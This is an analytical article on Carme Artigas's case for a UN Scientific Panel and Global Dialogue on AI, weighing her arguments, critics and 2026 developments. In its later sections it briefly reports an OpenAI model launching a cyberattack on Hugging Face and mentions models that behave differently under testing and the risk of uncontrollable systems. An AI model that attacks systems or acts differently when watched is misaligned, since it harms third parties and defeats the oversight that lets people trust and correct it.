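# Carme Artigas's case for a UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI

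## What did Carme Artigas ask the United Nations to create?

Carme Artigas is a Spanish technology executive and former government official who co-chaired the expert group that advised the United Nations on AI governance in 2023 and 2024. She co-founded Synergic Partners, a data company that Telefónica bought in 2015, and was Spain's first Secretary of State for Digitalization and AI from 2020 to 2023. According to ADIA Lab's short biography, *Carme Artigas*, she played a crucial role in that post in advancing the EU AI Act while Spain held the EU presidency.

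The High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Artigas co-chaired, recommended seven new UN mechanisms in September 2024. The General Assembly created two of them in August 2025: a scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI and a recurring dialogue on AI governance open to every country. Artigas argued for both in interviews, press conferences and articles. She mostly spoke as co-chair, so her requests largely matched the Advisory Body's, but she pressed some of the seven proposals harder than others, and her favourites changed over the year.

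### The Advisory Body and what it could do

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. Governments could nominate candidates, and people could nominate themselves. Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). They included ministers and officials, professors, digital rights campaigners and executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Artigas shared the chair with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. All the members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their employers or governments. Donors, rather than the regular UN budget, paid for the small secretariat.

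The group met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore and consulted widely between meetings. It held 18 expert workshops, called "deep dives", on single subjects such as education, children or peace and security, with more than 500 specialists taking part. It also read over 250 written submissions and surveyed about 350 experts on the risks of AI. The UN counts more than 2,000 participants in all over the one-year project. Most of them were specialists, and none could commit a government to anything.

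The Advisory Body could only make recommendations. In the transcript of a Geneva press conference, the United Nations' *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024), Artigas describes it as a consultancy body for the Secretary-General, who could accept or reject what it recommended. A formal proposal would go to the member states only after he had decided.

Meanwhile, states were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation with a chapter on AI. The General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. Artigas was not negotiating the compact, so she needed diplomats to write her group's ideas into it. Even if they included all of them, governments would be free to ignore the results, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are political commitments. They can set up UN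 bodies and give UN staff work to do, but they do not legally bind states.

### The seven recommendations

The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out on 19 September 2024, three days before the vote on the Compact. The scientific panel stands first among its recommendations. The Advisory Body wanted 30 to 50 members from many disciplines, balanced by region and gender, who would serve as unpaid volunteers for an initial period of three to five years. They would write three kinds of document:

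- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, marking where scientists agree and where they need more research
- quarterly digests on uses of AI that could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030
- occasional reports on new risks or on gaps in governance, as they come up

The panel would collect, condense and translate others' findings, and would not necessarily do its own research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does much the same for climate science, although the Advisory Body warned against copying that model directly. Members would meet mostly online, with perhaps two meetings a year in person, and could form working groups with outside experts. A steering committee would set the research agenda. At least five publications a year is a heavy load for volunteers, so the staffed office listed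 last among the recommendations is more important than it looks.

The second recommendation was the policy dialogue. Governments and other participants would meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings in New York, Geneva and cities in the Global South (roughly, the developing countries). One meeting could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Each session would include time for governments to describe their national approaches and time for companies and civil society groups. Participants would compare good practice, look for common ways to implement governance measures, discuss the panel's reports, and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed a state's ability to respond. They would not negotiate or make decisions. The Advisory Body suggested that all states could take part, or that a rotating, regionally balanced group could handle particular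 items.

The other five recommendations dealt with standards, resources and staff.

- An AI standards exchange would bring standards organisations, companies and civil society together to keep a common register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems. The main international standards bodies had adopted 117 AI-related standards by June 2024, without agreed definitions of words like "fairness" and "safety".
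- A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated centres that train public officials and give researchers access to computing power and data for local projects.
- A global fund for AI would help pay for that access in countries that cannot afford it. The Advisory Body put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind.
- A global AI data framework would set out shared definitions and principles for training data, with model contracts for sharing it across borders. It would not create new legal rights.
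- A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support the other six and coordinate the UN's own agencies.

### The campaign, from December 2023 to September 2024

The Advisory Body's interim report of 21 December 2023 listed seven functions that should be performed internationally, but it did not yet propose either institution or say who should perform them. Manyika explained this order of work to reporters at Davos the next month, saying that form should follow function, as recorded in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*. The first function was already close to the later panel. The Royal Society's *UN role in international AI governance* summarises it as regular assessments by independent experts of where AI was heading, possibly every six months, similar to the IPCC's work.

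On the day of the interim report, Artigas also published *What Global AI Governance Must Do* with Manyika and two other members, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the technology policy specialist Marietje Schaake (Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues, 2023). They asked for "objective assessments of the state of AI" and an observatory to track its effects on society. They complained that most of the world had no voice in existing discussions, but did not yet propose a forum to fix that. They also wrote that accountability "and even enforcement action" were needed, but none of the seven recommendations nine months later included enforcement.

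By the following spring, Artigas's proposals included the forum. In an interview at a conference in Lisbon (Notícias ao Minuto, *UN advisory board report on AI due by mid-July*), she described a platform for discussing AI risk, technical compatibility and the convergence of laws, supported by a small coordination office. But she singled out the global fund as a measure she would like to recommend. She thought the whole package was "very feasible" and expected the difficulty to be convincing everyone that it was the right way to go.

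The Geneva press conference followed on 27 August, three weeks before publication, when she could not yet disclose the recommendations. She argued there that no existing initiative included every country and that the UN was the right place for one that did. Reporters from the Associated Press and Reuters asked whether any of the proposals would be enforceable or binding. She and Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese lecturer who sat on the Advisory Body with her, could only answer that these were recommendations for states to consider.

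A week later she spoke in Santander at the annual meeting of AMETIC, the trade association of Spain's digital industry. Google and Microsoft were among the sponsors. She spoke largely about competitiveness. According to AMETIC's press release, *Carme Artigas, copresidenta del Órgano Consultivo de Alto Nivel sobre IA* (2024), she put the share of industry using AI at 55 per cent in the United States, 77 per cent in China and 15 per cent in Europe. She also warned that if states did not approve the measures about to go before the General Assembly, "no existirá una gobernanza global" (there will be no global governance), according to the Spanish trade magazine Newsbook.

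She sounded more relaxed in a PBS interview on 20 September, two days before the vote. In *U.N. Report Warns AI May Increase Global Tech Inequality* (2024), she called the scientific panel one of the most important recommendations and stressed that companies would have a seat in the policy dialogue. She said the immediate step was to win the member states' support for the Compact. If they did not adopt the recommendations, she said, the discussion should start with society instead. She expected a public conversation either way.

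The two positions are hard to reconcile fully. In Santander, Artigas treated everything as dependent on approval, while on PBS she treated a refusal as something that would move the argument elsewhere. Her definition of governance helps a little, because it covers the instruments that get companies and governments to behave ethically, and a public debate is not such an instrument. The fallback therefore looks like a way to keep campaigning after a defeat rather than a substitute for winning. She had already remarked in Lisbon that "ultimately, we are putting the conversation on the agenda".

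The Santander warning, on the other hand, was either too strong or close to a truism. A failed vote would have left the EU AI Act and the G7 and OECD initiatives in place. There would have been no arrangement that included every country, but if that is what "global" means, the warning is true by definition. States were also voting on the Compact, whose negotiators had taken up some of the Advisory Body's proposals, and not on the seven recommendations themselves, as her audience may have assumed.

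Artigas and her co-chair, Manyika, published the campaign's last article of that month, *Unlocking AI's potential for all* (2024), in The Jordan Times on 29 September. They gave two paragraphs to the scientific panel and suggested that it could also investigate particular questions, such as how AI might help to treat neglected diseases. They covered the policy dialogue in half a sentence, listing "an inclusive policy forum" alongside the standards exchange. They did not mention that states had agreed a week earlier to set up the panel and the dialogue.

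### Company influence on the Advisory Body

Manyika's name on that article is relevant to an objection Artigas had already faced in Geneva, where a journalist from The UN Brief asked her whether technology companies had too large a role in the Advisory Body and were shaping the rules to suit themselves. Artigas disagreed, "at least in my experience". According to the United Nations transcript, she pointed to the strong presence of NGOs and academics, said that the different views had equal representation, and added that chairing such a group sometimes meant acting as referee. Ndiaye answered that a body meant to bring everyone together should include companies too.

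She has a good case on numbers. According to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, five of the 39 members worked for technology companies: Manyika, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati of OpenAI, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, and Nazneen Rajani, who ran a start-up called Collinear AI. About fifteen came from universities and research institutes. The company members were not a bloc either. Rajani promoted the 2024 report in *Fortune* under a headline about Big Tech and rich nations hijacking AI. The full advisory body wrote that leaving governance to a few developers, or to the countries that host them, would be "deeply unfair".

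But the journalist had asked about influence, which a head count only partly measures. One of the five, Manyika, co-chaired the group, sat on its Executive Committee and signed both articles in which the co-chairs explained the work to the public. He served in a personal capacity and did not speak for Google, but he still worked there, and the company had an obvious commercial interest in how much oversight the group would recommend. Google was also a visible partner at the summit that adopted the Compact, where its chief executive announced a $120 million fund for AI education, according to the secretariat's slides, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity*.

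None of this is evidence that Google skewed the recommendations. The Advisory Body said it did not propose a strong regulator, the choice most likely to raise suspicion about a chair from Google, because governments had little appetite for one. Artigas, who did not work for Google, had said much the same in Lisbon. But outsiders have little to check this explanation against. The Advisory Body called its report a "majority consensus", a phrase that doesn't show who objected to what, and CEPA's *UN Attempts AI Power Grab*, a critical commentary from a Washington think tank, faulted the UN for working in a "secretive, opaque fashion". Artigas's answer addresses over-representation but not the question of the chair.

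The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a stricter design for the later panel. Its expert committee would consist of scientists and technical experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and companies could give their views through a separate advisory council. Under a similar rule, Manyika could have advised the Advisory Body but not chaired it. The rule would also have excluded the ministers and, for the first two months, Artigas herself, who remained Secretary of State until 28 December 2023. The 2024 report contains no such rule for the scientific panel. The Advisory Body suggested filling the panel through a mix of government nominations and self-nominations, "comparable to how the Advisory Body was established". Critics were asking about the panel's independence within months of its first meetings.

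## Why did she want a scientific panel and a dialogue open to every country?

Artigas gave her general case for acting through the UN at the Geneva press conference of 27 August 2024. According to the United Nations transcript, she listed three advantages of governing AI globally:

- **Equity.** All of humanity should share AI's benefits and burdens, so every country should help decide how to govern it, with room to experiment and adapt locally.
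- **Effectiveness.** Countries can pool knowledge, make their rules compatible and avoid a race to the bottom on safety. To do this they need to include countries that are not like-minded.
- **Efficiency.** A global approach can connect existing organisations and build on commitments that governments have already made.

Only the equity argument leads directly to a forum open to every country. A small office could provide the coordination that efficiency calls for. Whether effectiveness requires every country depends on the problem. Compatible rules for everyday uses of AI need nearly every country, but a race to the bottom on the most advanced models involves the few states whose companies build them. In a footnote to its 2024 report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argued that any red lines would need global buy-in, but conceded that the most advanced systems, arguably the ones it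 matters most to control, were becoming more expensive. That suggests fewer countries would be essential, at least for a while.

### Seven countries and 118

Her argument for the dialogue runs roughly as follows:

1. AI affects people in every country.
2. People should have a say in governing a technology that affects them.
3. Existing international initiatives leave most countries out.
4. So there should be a forum that every country can join, and the UN is the natural host.

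To support the third premise, she said in Santander in early September 2024 that seven countries were in all the big international initiatives and 118 were in none, Newsbook reported. The same figures appeared in her PBS interview on 20 September and in her article with Manyika in The Jordan Times on 29 September.

The Advisory Body had sampled seven initiatives: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. The seven countries that were party to all of them are the members of the G7, and no other country could have been, because the sample included the G7 statement. Two other countries took part in all six of the remaining initiatives, so without that statement the number rises to nine, though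 participation is still narrow.

The argument rests on the count of 118 countries because that count does not depend on the G7 statement. The 118 include 48 of 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the UN's group of Western European and other states.

The sample excludes regional initiatives and the UN's own work, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. If the resolutions were included, every UN member would have been in at least one initiative. The Jordan Times article specifies "non-UN", but Newsbook's account of the Santander talk omits that qualification, without which the claim is wrong. Countries outside the founding groups can also sign up to several of the initiatives, including the OECD principles.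 The Advisory Body replied that this might not bring representation fast enough. A stronger reply is that a country joining later mostly signs a text that others wrote.

Absence also affects what gets discussed. The Advisory Body noted that the major initiatives paid little attention to some regions' priorities, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict. Artigas made a related point in Geneva. Her group's survey had found that experts in different countries perceived different risks, and she complained that the 2023 safety summit had moved the conversation from fairness to safety. This is better evidence for her conclusion than the count, because it shows what the missing countries might have changed. Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still make the decisive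 choices in these forums, even where companies and civil society take part, so the absence of governments matters particularly.

### From a seat to computing power

Artigas also linked the dialogue to the AI divide, the gap between countries that have the data, computing power and talent to build and use AI and those that do not. In Santander she asked how anyone could expect equal benefits without equal access. On PBS she added that equal access required poorer countries to take part in the new UN instruments.

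Computing power for AI is distributed very unequally. In 2024 the Advisory Body found that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country, although it called this a rough proxy. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for all other countries, including Japan and those in Europe.

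Access is necessary for equal benefits but not enough. The Scientific Panel's experts wrote that countries also need skills, data, suitable ways of working and institutions to make AI tools useful. This is consistent with Artigas's argument, since she counted talent as part of access and never said that computers would be enough.

The argument that a seat in the dialogue would give countries access to AI is much weaker than the argument that it would give them a say. When the PBS interviewer asked whether she would phone Microsoft's chief executive and request a few data centres for other countries, she said the problem had a lot to do with geopolitics and "we're not messing into that". The proposed fund and capacity network were meant to improve access, but even with them the Advisory Body thought it unrealistic to promise computing power that the richest countries struggle to get. A seat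 might help indirectly if governments use it to find partners or press donors, but a dialogue without the fund would probably leave access much as it was.

### What companies need not publish

Her argument for the scientific panel starts from who does the research:

1. Private companies do most AI research.
2. They have no duty to publish it.
3. So policymakers lack facts about AI's risks and opportunities.
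4. An independent scientific panel should supply them.

Artigas said in Geneva that for the first time ever a technology was coming mostly from private laboratories "not obliged to publish their information". In Santander she put the public share of AI development at barely 10 per cent. On PBS she concluded that the panel was needed for transparency on risks and opportunities. "First time ever" is an exaggeration, since the transistor came from a telephone company's laboratory, but her argument does not depend on it.

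The problem is in the last step of the argument, because the panel she proposed would mainly review research that others had made available. If a company tests a model, finds something alarming and keeps the results to itself, fifty scientists reading the literature will not find them. The argument relies most heavily on its second premise, that companies have no duty to publish, and the obvious remedy is to require them to publish, or at least to tell a regulator. Medicines regulators see the results of drug trials because companies must submit them to get a drug approved, and a panel of pharmacologists reading journals would be a poor substitute for that requirement.

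The Advisory Body hoped that the UN could offer researchers a "safe harbour" for exchanging ideas and that companies would share information. In a discussion of open and closed AI systems, it said some disclosure of data was essential for understanding how models perform, and it wanted the panel to coordinate work on degrees of openness. Artigas spoke in Geneva of monitoring systems to make companies accountable. But none of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations would have required a company to disclose anything.

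A panel is better suited to another problem the Advisory Body described, that there is too much information about AI and policymakers struggle to separate fact from hype. Even for this problem, the published research is skewed. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that industry funds much AI research, which favours commercial applications over the study of social effects. In July 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported the new Scientific Panel's finding that the companies building AI still run many of the safety assessments themselves. Artigas's premises therefore support disclosure duties at least as strongly as they support a panel. The two would work well together, since many governments would need help interpreting the disclosures.

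### Was it too early, and would it slow innovation?

In Geneva, the Associated Press reporter asked whether the group was acting prematurely, given how fast AI was changing. Ndiaye answered first that an unknown future was a reason to think about it together. Artigas added that the group had considered short-, medium- and long-term risks because the debate kept changing. She and Manyika wrote in The Jordan Times that "uncertainty should not lead to inaction". On PBS, she said the world could not "wait until the harm is done", because some of it might be irreversible, and that the proposed instruments could evolve.

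This reply works well for the two bodies she wanted. A panel that reports every year and a forum that makes no rules create few commitments that would be hard to reverse, and uncertainty is a reason to have the panel. The objection is stronger against detailed regulation, which can fix the wrong requirements in place. The Scientific Panel's experts have since described an "evidence dilemma" in the United Nations preliminary report, in which policymakers may get the evidence they need too late to act on it.

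She answered that governance enables innovation. On PBS, she said consumers will adopt AI massively if they trust it. The evidence for this is weaker. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the same preliminary report, and they did not wait for global governance. Her own Santander figures don't support her claim either, since they put industrial use of AI far lower in Europe, which had just passed the most comprehensive AI law, than in the United States or China. The law was too new to have caused the gap, but nothing in the figures suggests that a lack of rules had held back the other two. She could have answered more simply that an advisory panel and a discussion forum impose no compliance costs on anyone.

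### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Governments already had an international scientific report on AI when Artigas made her case. They started it after the 2023 Bletchley summit, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Over 30 countries, along with organisations including the UN, nominated advisers for it. A second panel could duplicate this work and compete for the same scientists.

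The usual reply is that Bengio's safety report and the UN Scientific Panel have different scopes. The report covers emerging risks from the most advanced AI and is intended to complement broader assessments such as the UN's, while the panel also covers benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats the two as parallel routes to scientific consensus and cites advice that the panel should cover both risks and benefits to engage as many states as possible. The Advisory Body had also wanted its proposed panel to build on the safety report.

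The division is imperfect because the Scientific Panel's preliminary report also discusses cyberattacks, loss of control and models that behave differently under testing. Bengio now co-chairs that panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. His double role should reduce repetition, but it also makes the UN assessment less independent of the first report. The best remaining argument for a separate UN panel is that governments with no part in the first report may take more notice of one that their own General Assembly commissioned.

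### The comparison with the IPCC

The Advisory Body compared the link between its panel and its dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conferences. The comparison is useful for showing how scientists inform governments, but it is inaccurate in three ways.

The first is speed. The IPCC produced six major assessments in 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). An AI panel on that schedule would be too slow to be useful, and even one that reports annually will struggle to keep up. The Scientific Panel's experts cite a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about three to eight times longer between annual reports.

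The second is government involvement. Oweke explains that governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. Their involvement slows the process and exposes it to politics, but it also makes the findings harder for them to disown. The Scientific Panel works more independently and quickly, so it has to win governments' acceptance some other way.

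The third is access to evidence. Climate scientists can draw on a large public record of measurements, while AI companies hold much of the information an AI panel would want. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels bring in private-sector insights without creating conflicts of interest. This is sensible, but companies would still choose what to contribute.

Comparing the climate conferences to the dialogue also overstates the dialogue's role, because governments negotiate agreements at those conferences and would not do so in the forum Artigas's group proposed.

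### The case for smaller groups

The strongest objection to a universal forum is that smaller groups may achieve more. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that like-minded allies can cooperate most deeply on AI, while wider bodies have less common ground. They expect little deep cooperation between the United States and China at the UN, and say no broader consensus on military AI is possible until those two countries agree. They prefer many overlapping groups that can expand, and think it is too early to consolidate AI governance.

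The Advisory Body accepted that selective groups made sense early on, but argued that they could undermine their own goals. A group cannot make rules compatible worldwide, or build a shared understanding of the science, without the countries outside it. Membership also shifts. Brazil, China and Ireland backed the declaration at Bletchley but not the ministerial statement at the next summit in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand backed only the Seoul statement. The Advisory Body therefore called for a "stable home" at the UN.

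China is the hardest case for the small-group approach. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so an alliance of like-minded democracies excludes one side of the rivalry most likely to produce a race to the bottom. The UN includes both countries, but shared membership does not guarantee agreement. Direct talks between the two look like a more promising way to address their rivalry than either a G7 agreement or a meeting of 193 states.

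Artigas did not ask governments to close the smaller groups, so much of the disagreement is about where governments should focus their effort. She said in Geneva that the UN should complement existing initiatives, and Kerry and colleagues count the UN panel as part of the network they favour. Both approaches were under way in the summer of 2026. Within about six weeks, the G7 included AI executives in its leaders' summit in Évian and the UN convened all its member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

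Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* recommends linking the Scientific Panel with the international network of institutes that evaluate advanced AI. The institutes test AI systems, while the panel reviews existing research and has members from countries with no such institute.

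## How much authority did she want the UN to have over AI?

Artigas wanted the UN to have very little direct authority over AI. She expected national governments and the EU to make the binding rules, while the UN helped countries agree on risks, technical standards and a few basic principles.

### Ethics, governance and regulation

The PBS interviewer asked her whose laws on copyright, human rights and free speech a UN process would follow. Artigas replied that people confuse ethics, governance and regulation. Ethics, she said, is how companies and governments ought to behave, and governance is the set of instruments that get them to behave that way. Regulation is one of those instruments, along with market incentives, oversight boards and treaties.

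According to Newsbook, Artigas said in Santander that it was very good that all the big technology companies had ethics guides, but that governance was about mechanisms. If a company publishes a principle that its hiring software should not discriminate, that is ethics, and nothing happens if the company ignores it. It is governance through the market if large employers refuse to buy the software without an independent audit, and governance through regulation if a court can fine the company for discriminating.

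This distinction let her ask for global governance without a global law. She had helped negotiate the EU AI Act, but told PBS "it doesn't need to work for everyone", and said the UN was not trying to replace national leaders. She was not against strict rules, though, and in an October 2026 interview with Agenda Pública, a Spanish policy magazine, she argued that Europe can regulate the big technology companies despite depending on them, as it already does with energy companies.

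Artigas wanted every country to accept that AI should serve the common good and respect the UN Charter, international law and human rights, which she called "the bare minimum we should ask to any country". She thought countries could compete for market share and talent, but not on safety or human rights. A government that followed this principle would not attract AI companies by letting them skip safety tests that its neighbours require.

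Governments can easily accept this minimum because they have already accepted most of it. The Charter binds every UN member, and most have ratified the main human rights treaties. But they interpret these texts differently, which is what the interviewer was asking about. Artigas's own example was social scoring, the practice of rating people on their behaviour. The EU bans it, and she said other parts of the world widely accept it. If her minimum rules out social scoring, some governments don't accept the minimum. She seemed content to leave the matter to national law, so her minimum probably allows social scoring and would not settle one of the clearest disputes.

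### Her case against a new agency

The Advisory Body's terms of reference had invited it to consider what a new international AI agency might do and when to create one, but it decided not to recommend one. Shortly after publication, Artigas told a UN audience that the group felt existing frameworks were enough for its goals, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*.

She gave fuller reasons at a *Fortune* conference in New York on 11 November 2024. She said that many groups, treaties and guidelines already shape how UN members should approach AI, and that a new body would require a huge reorganisation (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains*). Her two examples were intellectual property, which has the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), and defence, which has "the Geneva Convention".

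Copyright is a reasonable example of an area where she wanted to avoid duplication. WIPO, the UN agency that administers copyright and patent treaties, was already discussing AI and copyright. It has not settled whether companies may train models on copyrighted work without permission, but there is little reason to think a second agency would do better.

Her examples are less helpful for AI safety. Two months earlier she had told PBS that there was no multilateral platform for collaboration on safety. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had also found that many UN entities deal with some part of AI governance but none covers it comprehensively. So there are good reasons to keep a new agency out of copyright and arms control, but they don't show that an existing body could check the most powerful AI systems, which is the main job people want an agency to do.

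Besides governments' lack of interest, the Advisory Body gave a more convincing reason, which was that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with enforcement powers. Demand has since changed somewhat, but the United States remains opposed. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio asked the UN Security Council for controls on AI, while President Trump rejected a global regulatory scheme, according to La Nación's *Los líderes tecnológicos llevaron la alarma por la inteligencia artificial* (2026). An agency without the United States would have no authority over many of the companies it most needed to supervise.

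### Autonomous weapons

Artigas also used the phrase "Geneva Convention" on PBS. She said the Advisory Body was calling for a treaty in 2026 to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and that the Geneva Convention was the place to discuss it.

She appears to have mixed up two sets of agreements. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, which restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the group of government experts that meets under the 1980 treaty. The mistake does not affect her main point, since a forum did exist.

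On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in that forum agreed to start developing international rules but did not agree on a treaty, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Even if the experts finish on time, their text will come about two years later than Artigas hoped, and it may not include a ban.

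This case both weakens and supports her argument against an agency. Governments can have a forum for a subject and still fail to agree on rules there. But the governments that slowed these talks would also have sat in any new agency, and could have slowed it too.

### When might a stronger institution become necessary?

The Advisory Body did not rule out an agency for good. It wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement. It suggested three possible triggers:

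- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which it said did not exist in 2024

An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. One precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology in return for safeguards, including inspections. The Advisory Body thought the comparison was limited, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. The IAEA's approach is better suited to the training of the most advanced AI models, which takes very large data centres that inspectors could find, but it suits finished models badly because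 they are easy to copy.

The triggers are vague, and the Advisory Body did not assign anyone to decide when one had been met. It suggested the scientific panel could commission research on the question and left any formal decision to states. It also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might make any response too late, which is a reason to define the triggers in advance.

The world has arguably already reached the first trigger. In 2026 OpenAI's most powerful model launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Frisach (2026), in *La veritat que s'amaga darrere del pànic*, describes this as the episode that really made the industry's executives react. In June the Scientific Panel warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, either by itself or through human misuse, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The Advisory Body's trigger was only the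 prospect of an uncontainable system, so the attack need not prove that one already exists.

Artigas's reported remarks on an agency went less far than the 2024 report. The Advisory Body based its case against an agency on the circumstances of 2024 and expected its calculations to change if the risks grew. Her reason was that other bodies already did the work, which didn't depend on how dangerous AI became. She may well have accepted the report's conditions for reconsidering an agency, since she had co-chaired the group that wrote them and *Fortune* published only a short account of her talk. Still, her audience in New York could easily have missed that her group considered an agency unnecessary only for now.

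### A pause, and which risk came first

Her views on the dangers of AI help explain why she was satisfied with light institutions. In a UN News interview on 28 December 2023, *The UN’s role in setting international rules on AI*, the interviewer asked about the experts who had called for a pause in AI research that year. She said it was "a little bit naive to ask for a pause in innovation" and that the world should speed up research to find solutions.

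The best-known proposal was slightly different. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and left other research free to continue. "Naive" better described the letter's chances of success, because the leading companies did not stop.

In the same interview she said the real existential risk was that people would go mad because they could no longer believe what they saw, heard or read, not an "Armageddon created by robots". She gave little argument for this ranking, and the two dangers are linked, because a public that cannot agree on what is true would find it harder to respond to any other threat from AI, including loss of control.

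She held these views at the end of 2023. By September 2024 she was mentioning long-term safety risks alongside short-term threats to fundamental values. In the October 2026 Agenda Pública interview, she still named the freedom to form one's own opinion as the great right under threat from AI, though she was talking about rights and did not rank this threat against extinction.

Pauses in AI development now seem less far-fetched. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Both pauses were short, and each company acted alone, so they are little evidence of whether rivals would accept a longer joint pause.

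### Can advice and discussion restrain anyone?

The main objection to Artigas's design is that it gives nobody the power to stop dangerous AI. A company could read the panel's report, send a delegate to the dialogue and still release a dangerous model, and a government could do the same with a surveillance system. The Advisory Body recognised this problem, writing that compliance in AI governance often depends on goodwill and that "practice belies rhetoric". It also concluded from nuclear history that good norms are necessary but not sufficient.

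Responding to a PBS interviewer's complaint that rules for AI go out of date, Artigas said the proposed instruments were "very agile" and could evolve. They were also meant to be quick to set up, since the Advisory Body had considered what was realistic within a year. Neither quality restrains anyone, because companies would be free to ignore an advisory report even if governments updated it every month.

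A better defence is that international bodies can sometimes penalise countries and companies without inspectors or a treaty. The Advisory Body's example was the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members review one another's compliance with common standards, and countries and companies that fall short damage their reputations. Aviation has a stronger penalty, since an airline that does not meet international safety standards can lose access to foreign markets. But both systems start from agreed standards and a way of checking compliance. The policy dialogue had neither, although governments could have used it to start building them.

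Artigas could also say that her design left restraining companies to national and regional law, not to the UN. This is consistent, and it works reasonably well where a large market such as the EU has binding rules, but badly if the countries where the leading companies are based choose not to regulate them. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that the agreement Trump reached with AI executives in September 2026 focused mainly on self-regulation.

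She also seems to have become less trusting of the industry. In 2024 she told PBS that companies were "very, very responsible", though they needed to improve their products. Artigas (2026) wrote in *La IA se ha caído de un guindo*, an opinion article for elDiario.es, that the AI industry had for years known about its own risks and avoided supervision. If she is right, the proposed dialogue's voluntary reporting of serious incidents was always going to miss some of the worst ones.

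### Guterres's call for independent oversight

António Guterres went further than Artigas's design when he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He was speaking on 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked for a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

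Some of this was already in the 2024 proposals. The scientific panel was meant to provide the shared understanding, and governments could use the dialogue to share information about incidents. The main additions are agreed safety measures and independent testing of AI systems. Testing would help with a basic weakness of the panel, which depends largely on what companies choose to publish. It would also let governments check whether anyone was competing on safety, which Artigas had said they must not do.

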